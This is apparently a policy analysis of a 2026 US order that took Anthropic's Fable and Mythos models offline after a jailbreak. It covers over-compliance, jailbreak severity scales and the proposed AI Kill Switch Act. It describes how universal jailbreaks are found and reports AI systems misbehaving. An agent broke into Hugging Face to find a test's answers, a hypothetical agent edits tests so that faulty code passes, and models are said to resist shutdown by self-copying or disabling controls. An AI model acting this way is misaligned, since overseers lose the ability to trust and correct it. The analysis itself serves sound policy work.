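The overall interruption rate can also be low even if a small group of people is interrupted often. Suppose defenders doing security work account for 2 per cent of sessions, and the classifiers interrupt 80 per cent of those but only 3 per cent of the rest. The overall rate is then about 4.5 per cent, which is within Anthropic's figure.

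A false alarm does much less damage than a refusal would. Fable 5 passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8, so the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models. Fable 5 also tells the user about the block, whereas the owners of the Indian websites got no warning when their sites disappeared from search results.

Over a long enough period, though, small interruptions could add up to more than the shutdown. If the new classifier diverts one extra session in 100, and people use the model at a steady rate, the diverted sessions would take 1,800 days, almost five years, to equal those lost in the 18-day shutdown. For a defender who has one extra session in five diverted, that would take only 90 days. The classifier could therefore do serious lasting harm to people who work on security, even if its effect on most users is trivial.

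If Anthropic is right that Amazon's technique unlocked only routine defensive work, the new classifier inconveniences defenders while keeping very little from attackers. Anthropic may have accepted that tradeoff to get its models back, in which case it was still over-complying, though more narrowly, after the blanket withdrawal ended. It may also have wanted more protection against untested variants of the technique.

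### Other models, for defenders and attackers

Capable alternatives limited both the harm and the benefit of the June order. In Anthropic's tests, models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, was filling the gap with its model GLM-5.2. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) notes that export controls on software and data have historically worked far worse than those on physical goods.

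The loss of a model does not necessarily hurt defenders and attackers equally. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the best model finds all of them while the next best finds eight. A defender who has to use the weaker model leaves two flaws open. If attackers also have to use it, they will probably miss the same two, so the defender is worse off only if attackers have something better.

Stamos told Axios that China was finding and stockpiling vulnerabilities, and the letter suggested that its government probably had private models better than the public ones. If that is right, the order weakened defenders without weakening their most dangerous opponents. The existence of such models is hard to verify because a government would keep them secret. Ordinary criminals are more likely to use whatever is publicly available, and the shutdown took Fable 5 away from them as well.

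The substitution argument works differently for Mythos 5. Only Glasswing's partner organisations had the model, so withdrawing it took a tool from defenders and almost nobody else. The withdrawal could have helped only against attackers who stole access or worked inside one of those organisations. Mythos 5 also had fewer close substitutes because, according to Stamos, only the Mythos models could build a complete attack. That capability is useful to a company testing its own defences.

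All this assumes that Anthropic was right about the bypass. A serious bypass would also have harmed people, such as patients at a hospital whose systems criminals shut down with the model's help. Anthropic had warned at launch that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage. The UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief early test, although outside testers in a separate programme had found none in more than 1,000 hours.

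Suppose the shutdown cost lawful users $100 million, and leaving a serious bypass open for the same 18 days would have caused $5 billion in damage. The shutdown would then be worthwhile if the chance that the bypass was serious was above 2 per cent. On the evening of 12 June, officials who had just heard from Amazon's chief executive could have believed the chance was that high. But a measure that stopped the same attacks for $10 million would have been better than the shutdown, whatever the chance.

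The case for the shutdown also depends on what officials learned while it lasted. If two weeks of testing had lowered the estimated chance of a serious bypass to 1 in 1,000, the expected damage over the next 18 days would have been $5 million, far less than what lawful users would have lost by staying offline.

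## Rules that make narrow compliance possible

A firm can choose a narrower measure than a shutdown only if the order permits one and the firm has the means to carry it out. Lawmakers and companies have tools for both, but most come from fields other than AI, so the evidence for them is indirect.

### Specific orders

Article 9 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* sets out what an order to remove illegal content must contain. *Decisions to act against illegal content*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists the main elements. The authority must cite its legal basis, explain why the content is illegal, identify itself, and give the provider clear enough information to find the content. The order must not cover more territory than its purpose strictly requires, so a post that breaks only German law should normally stay visible in Spain.

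According to Prighter's *Liability of Providers of Intermediary Services*, the provider must normally tell the affected user about the order by the time it acts on it, and give the reasons, the territory covered and the ways to appeal.

The Act's introductory text also says that orders should generally go to the provider that can act on the specific item (Hannes Snellman, *Liability of providers of intermediary services*). If one shop on a marketplace sells fake medicine, the marketplace can delete that listing, while the company that hosts the marketplace may only be able to shut down the whole site. The threshold for blocking an entire platform is much higher. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, describes it as essentially a refusal to remove illegal content, with a court also involved.

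These rules address unclear scope and missing reasons, but there is little evidence on how much they reduce over-removal. The American services that Urban and colleagues interviewed removed too much partly because complaints did not give the material's location, which suggests that precise orders would help. But two Indian news sites deleted whole runs of comments after complaints that each identified a single comment.

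An order can also be precise but far too broad. Lutnick's order named two models and covered every foreign person, although the risk he cited concerned military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country. With a territorial limit like the one in article 9, Lutnick could have restricted only the countries of concern. Anthropic could then have blocked internet addresses in those countries and kept serving Americans and Canadians, though Chinese agents using a VPN or a front company in Singapore would have been harder to stop.

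Mayer Brown suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could also be specific by publishing a control in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list, once it knows which technical features of a model worry it. Developers could then check a new model against the published thresholds before release. But officials need time to write good thresholds, so this would help more with the next model than with a jailbreak reported the night before.

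### Good faith and excessive blocking

Under Article 7 of the Digital Services Act, providers that voluntarily search for illegal content do not lose their protection from liability merely for searching, as long as they act diligently and in good faith. This removes one reason for a provider to avoid checking its own service, but it does not protect a provider that checks a doubtful post carefully and wrongly leaves it up. The Take It Down Act's protection for good-faith removals has the same gap. To encourage narrow compliance, a law has to protect firms when they leave content up.

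In an export order, officials could promise not to punish a firm when barred users get past a screen the officials have approved, as long as the firm keeps records and reports its mistakes. This would directly address the one-sided penalty.

The drawback is that a screen could stop 396,000 of 400,000 barred users and still miss most of the spies, because they have the best forged documents. A firm with a guaranteed defence also has little reason to improve its screen, so officials would have to keep testing it.

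The opposite approach is to make excessive blocking costly, which reduced wrongful takedowns in Fiala and Husovec's game. The European Union does this mildly. Platforms must give users at least six months to contest a removal for free. Users can also go to a certified outside body, whose decisions do not bind the platform, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from people who often send plainly unfounded ones.

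An AI company could use similar appeals to correct individual mistakes, such as a failed identity check, but they would do little against a shutdown.

A fine for shutting out lawful users would have to be very large to stop a firm from doing it. In the earlier example with a $20 margin, 600 of 1,000 users are lawful, and the screen lets in 4 barred users at $300,000 each. Serving everyone who passes brings the firm $1.2 million in fines and about $12,000 in margin. The firm would prefer to stay open only if the fine for each lawful user it shut out were more than about $1,980, or 99 times what it earns from that user. Forgiving honest mistakes would keep the same users online without exposing the firm to penalties both for serving users and for shutting them out.

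### The Huawei licence

A general licence is a permission that anyone who meets its conditions can use without applying. Governments often issue one alongside new sanctions. It eases short deadlines by giving firms a wind-down period, in which they can finish or transfer existing business.

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, and 68 of its affiliates to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send these companies anything covered by the export regulations. On 19 May, Google said it would cut ties with Huawei to comply. Commerce then issued a 90-day general licence, and on 21 May Google said it would work with Huawei for another 90 days (Meredith, 2019, *Google Reverses Decision to Cut Ties with Huawei*, CNBC).

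The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) let firms maintain Huawei networks under contracts signed by 16 May and send updates to Huawei handsets already available by that date. Firms could also tell Huawei about security flaws in its equipment and work with it on 5G standards. Before relying on the licence, an exporter had to write down how the transaction qualified and keep the statement on file. Other exports to Huawei stayed subject to a presumption of denial.

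Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said the licence gave phone operators time to make other arrangements and his department "space" to decide on long-term measures (US Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products*, 2019). Officials who act in a hurry may need a grace period as much as firms do.

A company can quickly narrow its withdrawal once a licence permits it, as Google's reversal shows. Because the licence changed what the law allowed, the reversal is not evidence that Google had over-complied at first.

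The IEEE, an engineering society that publishes scientific journals, provides a clearer case of over-compliance. On 22 May it issued guidance that restricted employees of the listed companies from editing or reviewing papers. Its president, Moura (2019), explained in *IEEE Lifts Restrictions on Editorial and Peer Review Activities* that the society had acted promptly to protect its volunteers from possible penalties and had also asked the government how far the controls applied to its work. After getting an answer, the IEEE replaced the guidance on 2 June, 11 days after issuing it (IEEE, 2019).

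The restriction ended once officials had clarified the rules, which is good evidence that doubt about scope can cause over-compliance. Complaints from members may also have made the society keener to ask for clarification. The general licence had not removed the doubt, even though it named the IEEE as a body where firms could work with Huawei on 5G standards. It did not mention peer review, and a list of permitted activities can leave people unsure about similar activities that it leaves out.

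The licence also lasted almost 15 months instead of the planned 90 days. Commerce extended it repeatedly, the last time to 13 August 2020, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020). When it ended, Commerce kept only the permission for cybersecurity research and vulnerability disclosure, as the law firm Davis Polk (2020) explains. The extensions kept existing phones and rural networks working, but they may have weakened operators' incentive to replace Huawei equipment.

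In June 2026, Lutnick could have let existing customers keep using Fable 5 for 30 days while Anthropic built a way to sort them. A grace period is riskier for a jailbroken model than for a rural phone network, because an attacker who learns the jailbreak can use it the same day. Officials could reduce the risk by excluding the dangerous function from the grace period, much as the Huawei licence excluded new handsets. They should also issue the licence with the order, because Commerce's four-day delay in 2019 was long enough for Google to announce that it was leaving.

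### Lists of approved users

When a firm lacks data on its users' nationalities, a list of approved users removes the need to work them out. One example is the set of organisations that Lutnick exempted for Mythos 5 on 26 June.

A secret list is hard to challenge. Axios reported that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" before granting that exemption, and that Lutnick had decided appropriate safeguards were in place. A hospital left off the list could not tell from this what it would have to change to get on, and a small security company could not tell whether its competitors already had the model. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that outcomes in June depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". He was writing about how the shutdown began, but an unpublished list gives people reason to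 suspect the same.

Some secrecy is reasonable because attackers would learn from a public list which power companies defend themselves with the model and which do not. Officials could keep the names secret but publish the criteria and the number of organisations approved in each industry. They could also open applications to anyone, decide on each one by a fixed date and give reasons for any refusal.

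Even a fair process would favour organisations with staff to fill in applications. Many of the independent open-source developers that AI Village worried about have no employer who could apply for them. Officials could let foundations that support open-source projects vouch for these developers, though each foundation would then have to vet them.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's bypass was, and they had no shared way to measure it. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria.

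| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do the same with other tools | The model does expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
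| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The assessor adds the scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The assessor can raise the final level, for instance when a narrow technique has uncovered a critical flaw in widely used software or when no quick fix exists. The assessor can't lower it.

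Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common software that was made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. At the other extreme, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

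Amazon's bypass would probably be rated CJS-0, because Anthropic's own tests showed that other models could do the same things. That was Anthropic's best argument in June, and on this scale it decides the score by itself. The criterion is reasonable, because withdrawing one model does little good if attackers can use another. But if a competitor released an equally capable model with no safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would be scored as less severe even though the public would be in more danger. The scale is better for deciding whether to restrict a particular model than for judging the total threat.

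*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes its own scale. Three of its criteria resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single answer or also in a long conversation or during a long task the model carries out alone. Depth matters because an attack usually takes many steps.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that jailbreak scores could mislead in the same way as scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, US agencies set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS scores, which do not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The government has since replaced that approach. The danger of a jailbreak also depends on the system involved, since a jailbroken customer-service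 chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken model that can change a company's live systems.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies it is used to assess, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a software security organisation, run it. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project, so he has a stake in that choice. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. That would give developers a common scale, but it would still come from the industry.

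A score helps with narrow compliance only if everyone knows what follows from it. CNAS suggests responses that range from patching the jailbreak, through restricting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off the public. Rasser proposes a similar ladder, with extra logging and narrower access in the middle. A regulator could combine their ideas with Anthropic's levels like this:

| Level | Response | Who loses access |
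|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Record the report | Nobody |
| CJS-1 | Patch and monitor | Nobody, apart from false alarms |
| CJS-2 | Patch by a deadline, with extra logging and limits on the affected function | Some users of that function |
| CJS-3 | Limit the function to verified users until outside testers confirm the fix | Unverified users of that function |
| CJS-4 | Switch off the function at once, or the whole model if the function cannot be isolated | Every user of the function, or everyone |

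Under these rules, even a CJS-3 rating for Amazon's bypass would have left Fable 5 online for most work. Anthropic would also have known how to end the restriction, which it could not learn from Lutnick's letter.

Once a level has consequences, a developer gains from a low one, and a competitor who reports the jailbreak may gain from a high one. CNAS therefore proposes that government testers at CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce the attack, try variants and run the same tests on other companies' models. Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to review Amazon's evidence, so officials would need to set a provisional level on the first day and correct it later.

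Anthropic has already used severity terms for a later model, Fable 5.1, reporting that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. That does not rule out that someone had found a high-severity one, which would still require restricting a function, according to the table.

### Preparing the product

Even a well-written order fails if the firm has no way to carry it out narrowly. An AI company can prepare by designing functions that it can switch off one at a time, separating customers into tiers, and verifying account owners.

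Anthropic already trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of security work. The most dangerous is prohibited use, such as writing ransomware. Next is high-risk dual use, which includes developing exploits and testing a client's defences by attacking them. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can find, and benign work includes debugging. Fable 5 is meant to block prohibited and high-risk use, and it also blocks much low-risk dual use as a safety margin.

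Anthropic has adjusted its safeguards for one subject without changing the others. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company narrowed its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. This is good evidence that a developer can restrict a single area of a model's abilities. Anthropic was less able to make exceptions for verified customers, and said it expected to block high-risk security work in Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit that work to "known good actors".

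A switch that relies on a classifier can fail in the same way as the safeguards that prompted the order. CNAS describes a method that the UK's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026 for attacking a model from outside. The attacker takes a batch of harmful requests that the model refuses and distorts the text until some get through, using the share that gets through as a score. The attacker then changes the attack text to raise the score while removing the distortion, until the plain requests work. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A company therefore needs other barriers, such as verified accounts for its riskiest functions.

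Preparation also does not guarantee narrow compliance. Bluesky kept all of Mississippi blocked while it was running age checks elsewhere. And a working switch makes restrictions easier to order. Officials who would hesitate to take a model away from every American company might readily and often order one function switched off for foreigners.

### The price of identity checks

Anthropic would have needed identity documents to sort its users by nationality on 12 June, even from people who only wanted help with homework or a cover letter. A thief who stole those records could link people's passports to their private conversations. Some users would stay away, including people without papers and those who rely on anonymity to ask about an illness or an abusive partner.

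Anthropic had already been keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it said had "real costs for us with customers". A permanent file of identity documents would intrude on privacy much more.

Checking only the people who want risky functions would greatly reduce the cost. If a company has 100 million users and 2 million want advanced security tools, it needs 2 million checks instead of 100 million. It could also pay an outside firm to examine the documents and report only whether a person qualifies, so no single company would hold both a user's passport and their conversations. Thieves could still target the outside firm.

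An identity check shows who someone is but little about what they plan to do. An American criminal would pass a nationality check that a Canadian hospital's security team would fail. Checking someone's employer and the systems they have permission to test is more relevant to the danger and doesn't require a database of nationalities that officials could use for the next order. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. This is sensible advice for a firm that fears another such order, but if every developer followed it, ordinary users would lose privacy because the government chose a poor criterion.

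### The June order, rewritten

The table takes phrases from Lutnick's letter, as NewsTimes quotes them, and other features of the order, and sets a narrower version beside each.

| June order | Narrower version | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Until further notice" | Ends after 30 days, or once government testers confirm the fix. Officials can renew it with written reasons | The restriction could lapse before officials understand the danger |
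| "individually-validated license" | A general licence lets Anthropic serve foreign users if it blocks requests to find or exploit software flaws from anyone it has not verified | Some attackers will get past the block |
| "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" | Covers answers to remote requests and copies of the model's weights, and nothing else | Officials cannot stretch the wording to something they overlooked |
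| "the Mythos or Fable models" | Fable 5 only. Glasswing partners keep Mythos 5 | A dishonest employee or stolen account at a partner could still misuse Mythos 5 |
| "any destination worldwide" | No access from the countries listed in section 744.22 | Those countries' agents can work from elsewhere |
| "any 'foreign person' wherever located" | Anthropic judges location by internet address and billing details, without checking nationality | VPN users and those countries' citizens abroad can get in |
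| Cites the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but, according to Anthropic, gives no specific details | A written explanation of how the models create that risk, with the technical evidence sent to Anthropic in confidence | The evidence could leak |
| Immediate effect | 12 hours to put the blocks in place | Attackers have 12 more hours |
| Threat of prosecution | No penalty for users who get past the agreed blocks, if Anthropic reports them promptly | Anthropic has less to fear from a careless mistake |

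The second row uses a licence condition because export law gives officials power over foreign users, not over Americans. Lutnick could not have used that law to order Anthropic to block a function for everyone, but he could have allowed foreign access on condition that Anthropic kept the function blocked for unverified users. Anthropic would have had to block it for unverified Americans too, because it could not tell them from foreign users. This would still have caused collateral harm, mostly to American programmers fixing their own code, but they could have used Fable 5 for everything else.

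Like the original, the rewritten order could lawfully reach ordinary users only if remote use of a model counts as an export.

The most serious loss is in the second row. Officials would have been relying on a hastily widened version of safeguards that Amazon's researchers had just beaten. Suppose the wider block stopped 90 per cent of attempts to use the technique, and attackers made 1,000 attempts a day. Over 18 days, 1,800 attempts would succeed, compared with none during a complete shutdown. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, attackers could have got the same help from another model, but if it was wrong, a single answer could have helped someone break into a hospital or a power company. Officials with good evidence of that danger would have had reason to keep Fable 5 offline until they had tested the wider block.

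## Emergency powers over AI models

Officials are sometimes right to order a whole model offline. If someone posts a working jailbreak on a public forum in the evening, thousands of people can copy it by morning, while the developer may need days to design and test a narrower block. Officials may also be unable to say publicly what worries them, because describing the flaw would tell attackers what to try. A narrow order also stops only the danger that officials already understand. If they tell a developer to block questions about hospital software, an attacker can disguise such a question as a translation exercise.

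Urgency is a reason to impose a restriction quickly, but not to keep it in place for weeks. Officials who need to keep the evidence secret from the public can usually still show it in confidence to the developer, who needs it to fix the flaw. The concern that a narrow order might miss the danger is harder to answer, because nobody can test a block against a technique they have not seen.

### When a broad order is worth its cost

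The earlier weighing of the June shutdown's costs and benefits follows a general rule. A broad order is better than a narrow one when

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the danger is real, H is the extra harm the broad order would prevent if it is, and C is the extra collateral damage the order would cause.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a complete shutdown costs lawful users $10 million a day more than switching off one function, but prevents an extra $1 billion a day of damage if the danger is real. The extra cost equals the expected benefit when p, the probability that the danger is real, is 10 million ÷ 1 billion, or 1 per cent. If officials put the probability at 5 per cent, the shutdown prevents an expected $50 million of extra damage a day at an extra cost of $10 million, so they should order it.

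Whether a full shutdown is justified depends on how well the narrow measure works. If switching off the function leaves only $100 million a day of damage, a full shutdown can prevent at most that much more, and the break-even chance rises to 10 per cent. Officials therefore have less reason to shut down a model if its developer can reliably isolate its dangerous functions.

Officials also need to count everyone the firm will cut off. Suppose an order bars 40 per cent of users, who together lose $4 million a day. If officials count only those users, the break-even chance is 0.4 per cent. But if the firm cannot tell who is barred and shuts everyone out, as Anthropic did in June, the cost is $10 million a day and the break-even chance is 1 per cent. Officials who used the lower figure and thought the danger had a 0.7 per cent chance of being real would issue the order and do more harm than good.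 They should include the extra loss if they can predict it, even if they blame the firm for it.

The main weakness of this test is that officials have to guess p and H. An official who imagines damage of $100 billion a day needs only a 1 in 10,000 chance to justify the same shutdown, and a large enough imagined disaster would justify any order. It would help if officials had to write down their estimates and someone outside the agency checked them, though there may be very little to check on the first evening.

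### Why an order should expire

Whether a shutdown is justified can change within days. Suppose officials initially put the chance that the danger is real at 5 per cent, and government testers spend a week trying to turn the jailbreak into a serious attack. The testers have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding if the danger is real and always fail if it is not. Failure would lower the chance that the danger is real to about 0.5 per cent, which is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.95). That is below the break-even point, so officials should lift the shutdown. If the testers succeed, the danger is certainly real, and the model should stay offline until the developer has fixed the jailbreak or found a narrower block that works.

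Officials have little incentive to lift a shutdown order in response to reassuring results. An extra day of shutdown does them almost no personal harm, but if they lift the order and an attack follows, people will blame them. A platform deciding whether to delete a doubtful video faces the same kind of one-sided penalty, because it risks punishment mainly for leaving the video up.

An expiry date helps because officials have to justify keeping the order, rather than the firm having to justify ending it. But officials can renew an order out of habit, just as the Commerce Department kept extending its 90-day Huawei licence for almost 15 months. Renewal should therefore require new evidence, such as the testers' results. An order could lapse before slow or difficult testing is finished, which is a reason to allow renewals but not to leave the order open-ended.

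### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of its hacking ability. The agent was looking for the test's answers, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026). The bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

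The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power at current US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. It can also apply to companies that build a covered system into their own products.

Cloud prices tend to fall, and if they halved, a model that took $150 million of computing would fall below the computing threshold. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so on a literal reading the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in June 2026. Regulators could avoid that result by treating a new model and its predecessors as one technology, or the secretary could change the definitions by rule.

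The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The text lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
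- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill requires a minimum amount of harm only for unintended conduct. Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent to repair some software without touching its tests, and the agent edits the tests so that the faulty software passes. The agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal, which requires no minimum harm, so this trivial episode could count as a loss of control. The bill defines its trigger at length, but a company could not be sure which everyday failures the definition covers.

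The trigger is also too narrow, because the secretary could not issue an emergency order over a credible risk, however serious, if no covered incident had happened yet. The text mentions credible risks only in its instructions for writing rules about companies' shutdown systems.

The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill would probably not have covered either. All four kinds of incident in the bill exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people look for a system's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

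Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and the agent had left that environment by the time it reached Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.

Amazon's work on Fable 5 also looks like structured testing, since its researchers deliberately prompted the model to find software flaws. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses. The government would have had a stronger case if criminals had used the same technique outside a test, because it could have argued that the model was acting against its developer's instructions in a high-stakes setting. But officials would have had to wait for someone to misuse the model.

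### From throttling to shutdown

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary would have to make rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop its system from producing answers, cut off users, and shut the system down. The company would also need to be able to suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern", which is the most useful ability for targeted compliance. If people are using a known jailbreak, for example, the company can suspend the accounts whose requests match it and keep serving everyone else.

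When making the rules, the secretary would have to consider requiring a wider set of tools. These include throttling a system (slowing it down or giving it less computing power), disabling one ability, suspending the whole system, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Lieu's office says the bill would require the ability to throttle a system, but under the bill's text the secretary would only have to consider requiring it.

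An emergency order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This requirement would protect lawful users better than a power to shut systems down without it, because a company could argue that suspending one group of accounts was enough. The order would also concern a system's behavior rather than its users, so a company would rarely need to know their nationality to obey.

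A company that disobeyed an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. Other violations of the bill could cost up to $2 million a day. The secretary could impose either fine only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing, and would have to consider the company's good-faith efforts to comply.

A daily maximum fine puts less pressure on a firm to shut out everyone than a fine for each barred user does. In the earlier example, about 6,600 of the million users who passed the screen were barred. At the maximum export fine of $374,474 each, the firm would owe about $2.5 billion. Under the Kill Switch bill, the same mistakes could cost at most $360 million over 18 days, and perhaps nothing, because the bill excuses trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company that let in a few barred users and promptly closed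 their accounts would probably avoid a fine, though letting in thousands might not count as trivial.

The maximum daily fine could also be too low. A company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would make about $27 million a day, more than the fine. But the company could not ignore the order just by paying the fine, because the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order.

### Notice and appeal

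A company that received an order would have to tell its users, as far as practical, about the order and how it might affect them. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the system had done, which would help investigators work out whether the danger was real. CISA would then verify that the company had complied.

The secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the decision, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the secretary to explain the decision to the company. The company could therefore receive an order without knowing what it had to fix.

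The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. A request to the secretary would not suspend the order, so a shutdown that cost lawful users $10 million a day could cost them $70 million before the company got its first answer. The bill gives these rights only to the company, although its customers might lose more.

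The order would have no end date. Courts could still overturn it, and a company could argue that a measure was no longer proportionate once the danger had passed. But the bill never requires the secretary to look at the evidence again after answering the company's request.

### Supporters, critics and Congress

Lieu's office argues that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June because no better power existed. This is a good argument for the Kill Switch bill, since its orders would not depend on users' nationality. However, the bill does not limit Commerce's export powers, so officials could still use them when the bill's conditions were inconvenient.

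Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects developers with good controls to release products sooner and win more demanding customers. That may be true of controls developers operate themselves, but a government power to switch off a supplier could deter customers. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern about businesses that depend on AI systems. The bill's option of moving them to an earlier model would reduce the problem.

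Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Voters who want developers to have a working shutdown switch may still disagree about when the government should be able to use it.

Semafor reports a more basic doubt about whether the switch would work. Models have already tried to resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the mechanism. The bill treats such resistance as a covered incident, but a developer cannot recall a copy running on someone else's computers, even if ordered to. This matters less for a jailbreak, because the developer still controls the model and the danger comes from its users.

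A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require developers to build a kill switch but let them decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill without the usual debate. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected that an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for analysing prescriptions.

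The size thresholds in Lieu's bill partly address Paul's objection, since a small medical software company would have no duties of its own. But if the company relied on a large developer's model, its product could still stop working when that developer received an order.

Leaving the power to shut down a model with the company avoids over-compliance by eliminating emergency orders, but it also leaves the decision to the party that loses sales from a shutdown. In June, Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor and officials disagreed. Under Kennedy's approach, Fable 5 would have stayed online, which would have been better if Anthropic was right and possibly disastrous if it was wrong.

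Paul wanted hearings first and said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a day on the Senate floor. Kennedy told Fox News that his Republican colleagues did not want to regulate AI (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Earlier that week, senators in both parties had told the Associated Press that no AI bill would advance, even though the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said the industry should slow down (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

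In late November, the AI Kill Switch Act was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast reports that House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November and will control the House in January. The bill therefore has a better chance of a House vote in 2027 than in 2026, but Kennedy's experience suggests the Senate would be harder.

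### Executive Order 14409 and its secret framework

On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary review of powerful models before their release. The executive order did not create a power to withdraw a model already in use.

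The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

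Like OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, a review before release cuts off no existing users, but it cannot find everything. Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its public release, and the government would still have needed some response to a jailbreak that its own testers had missed.

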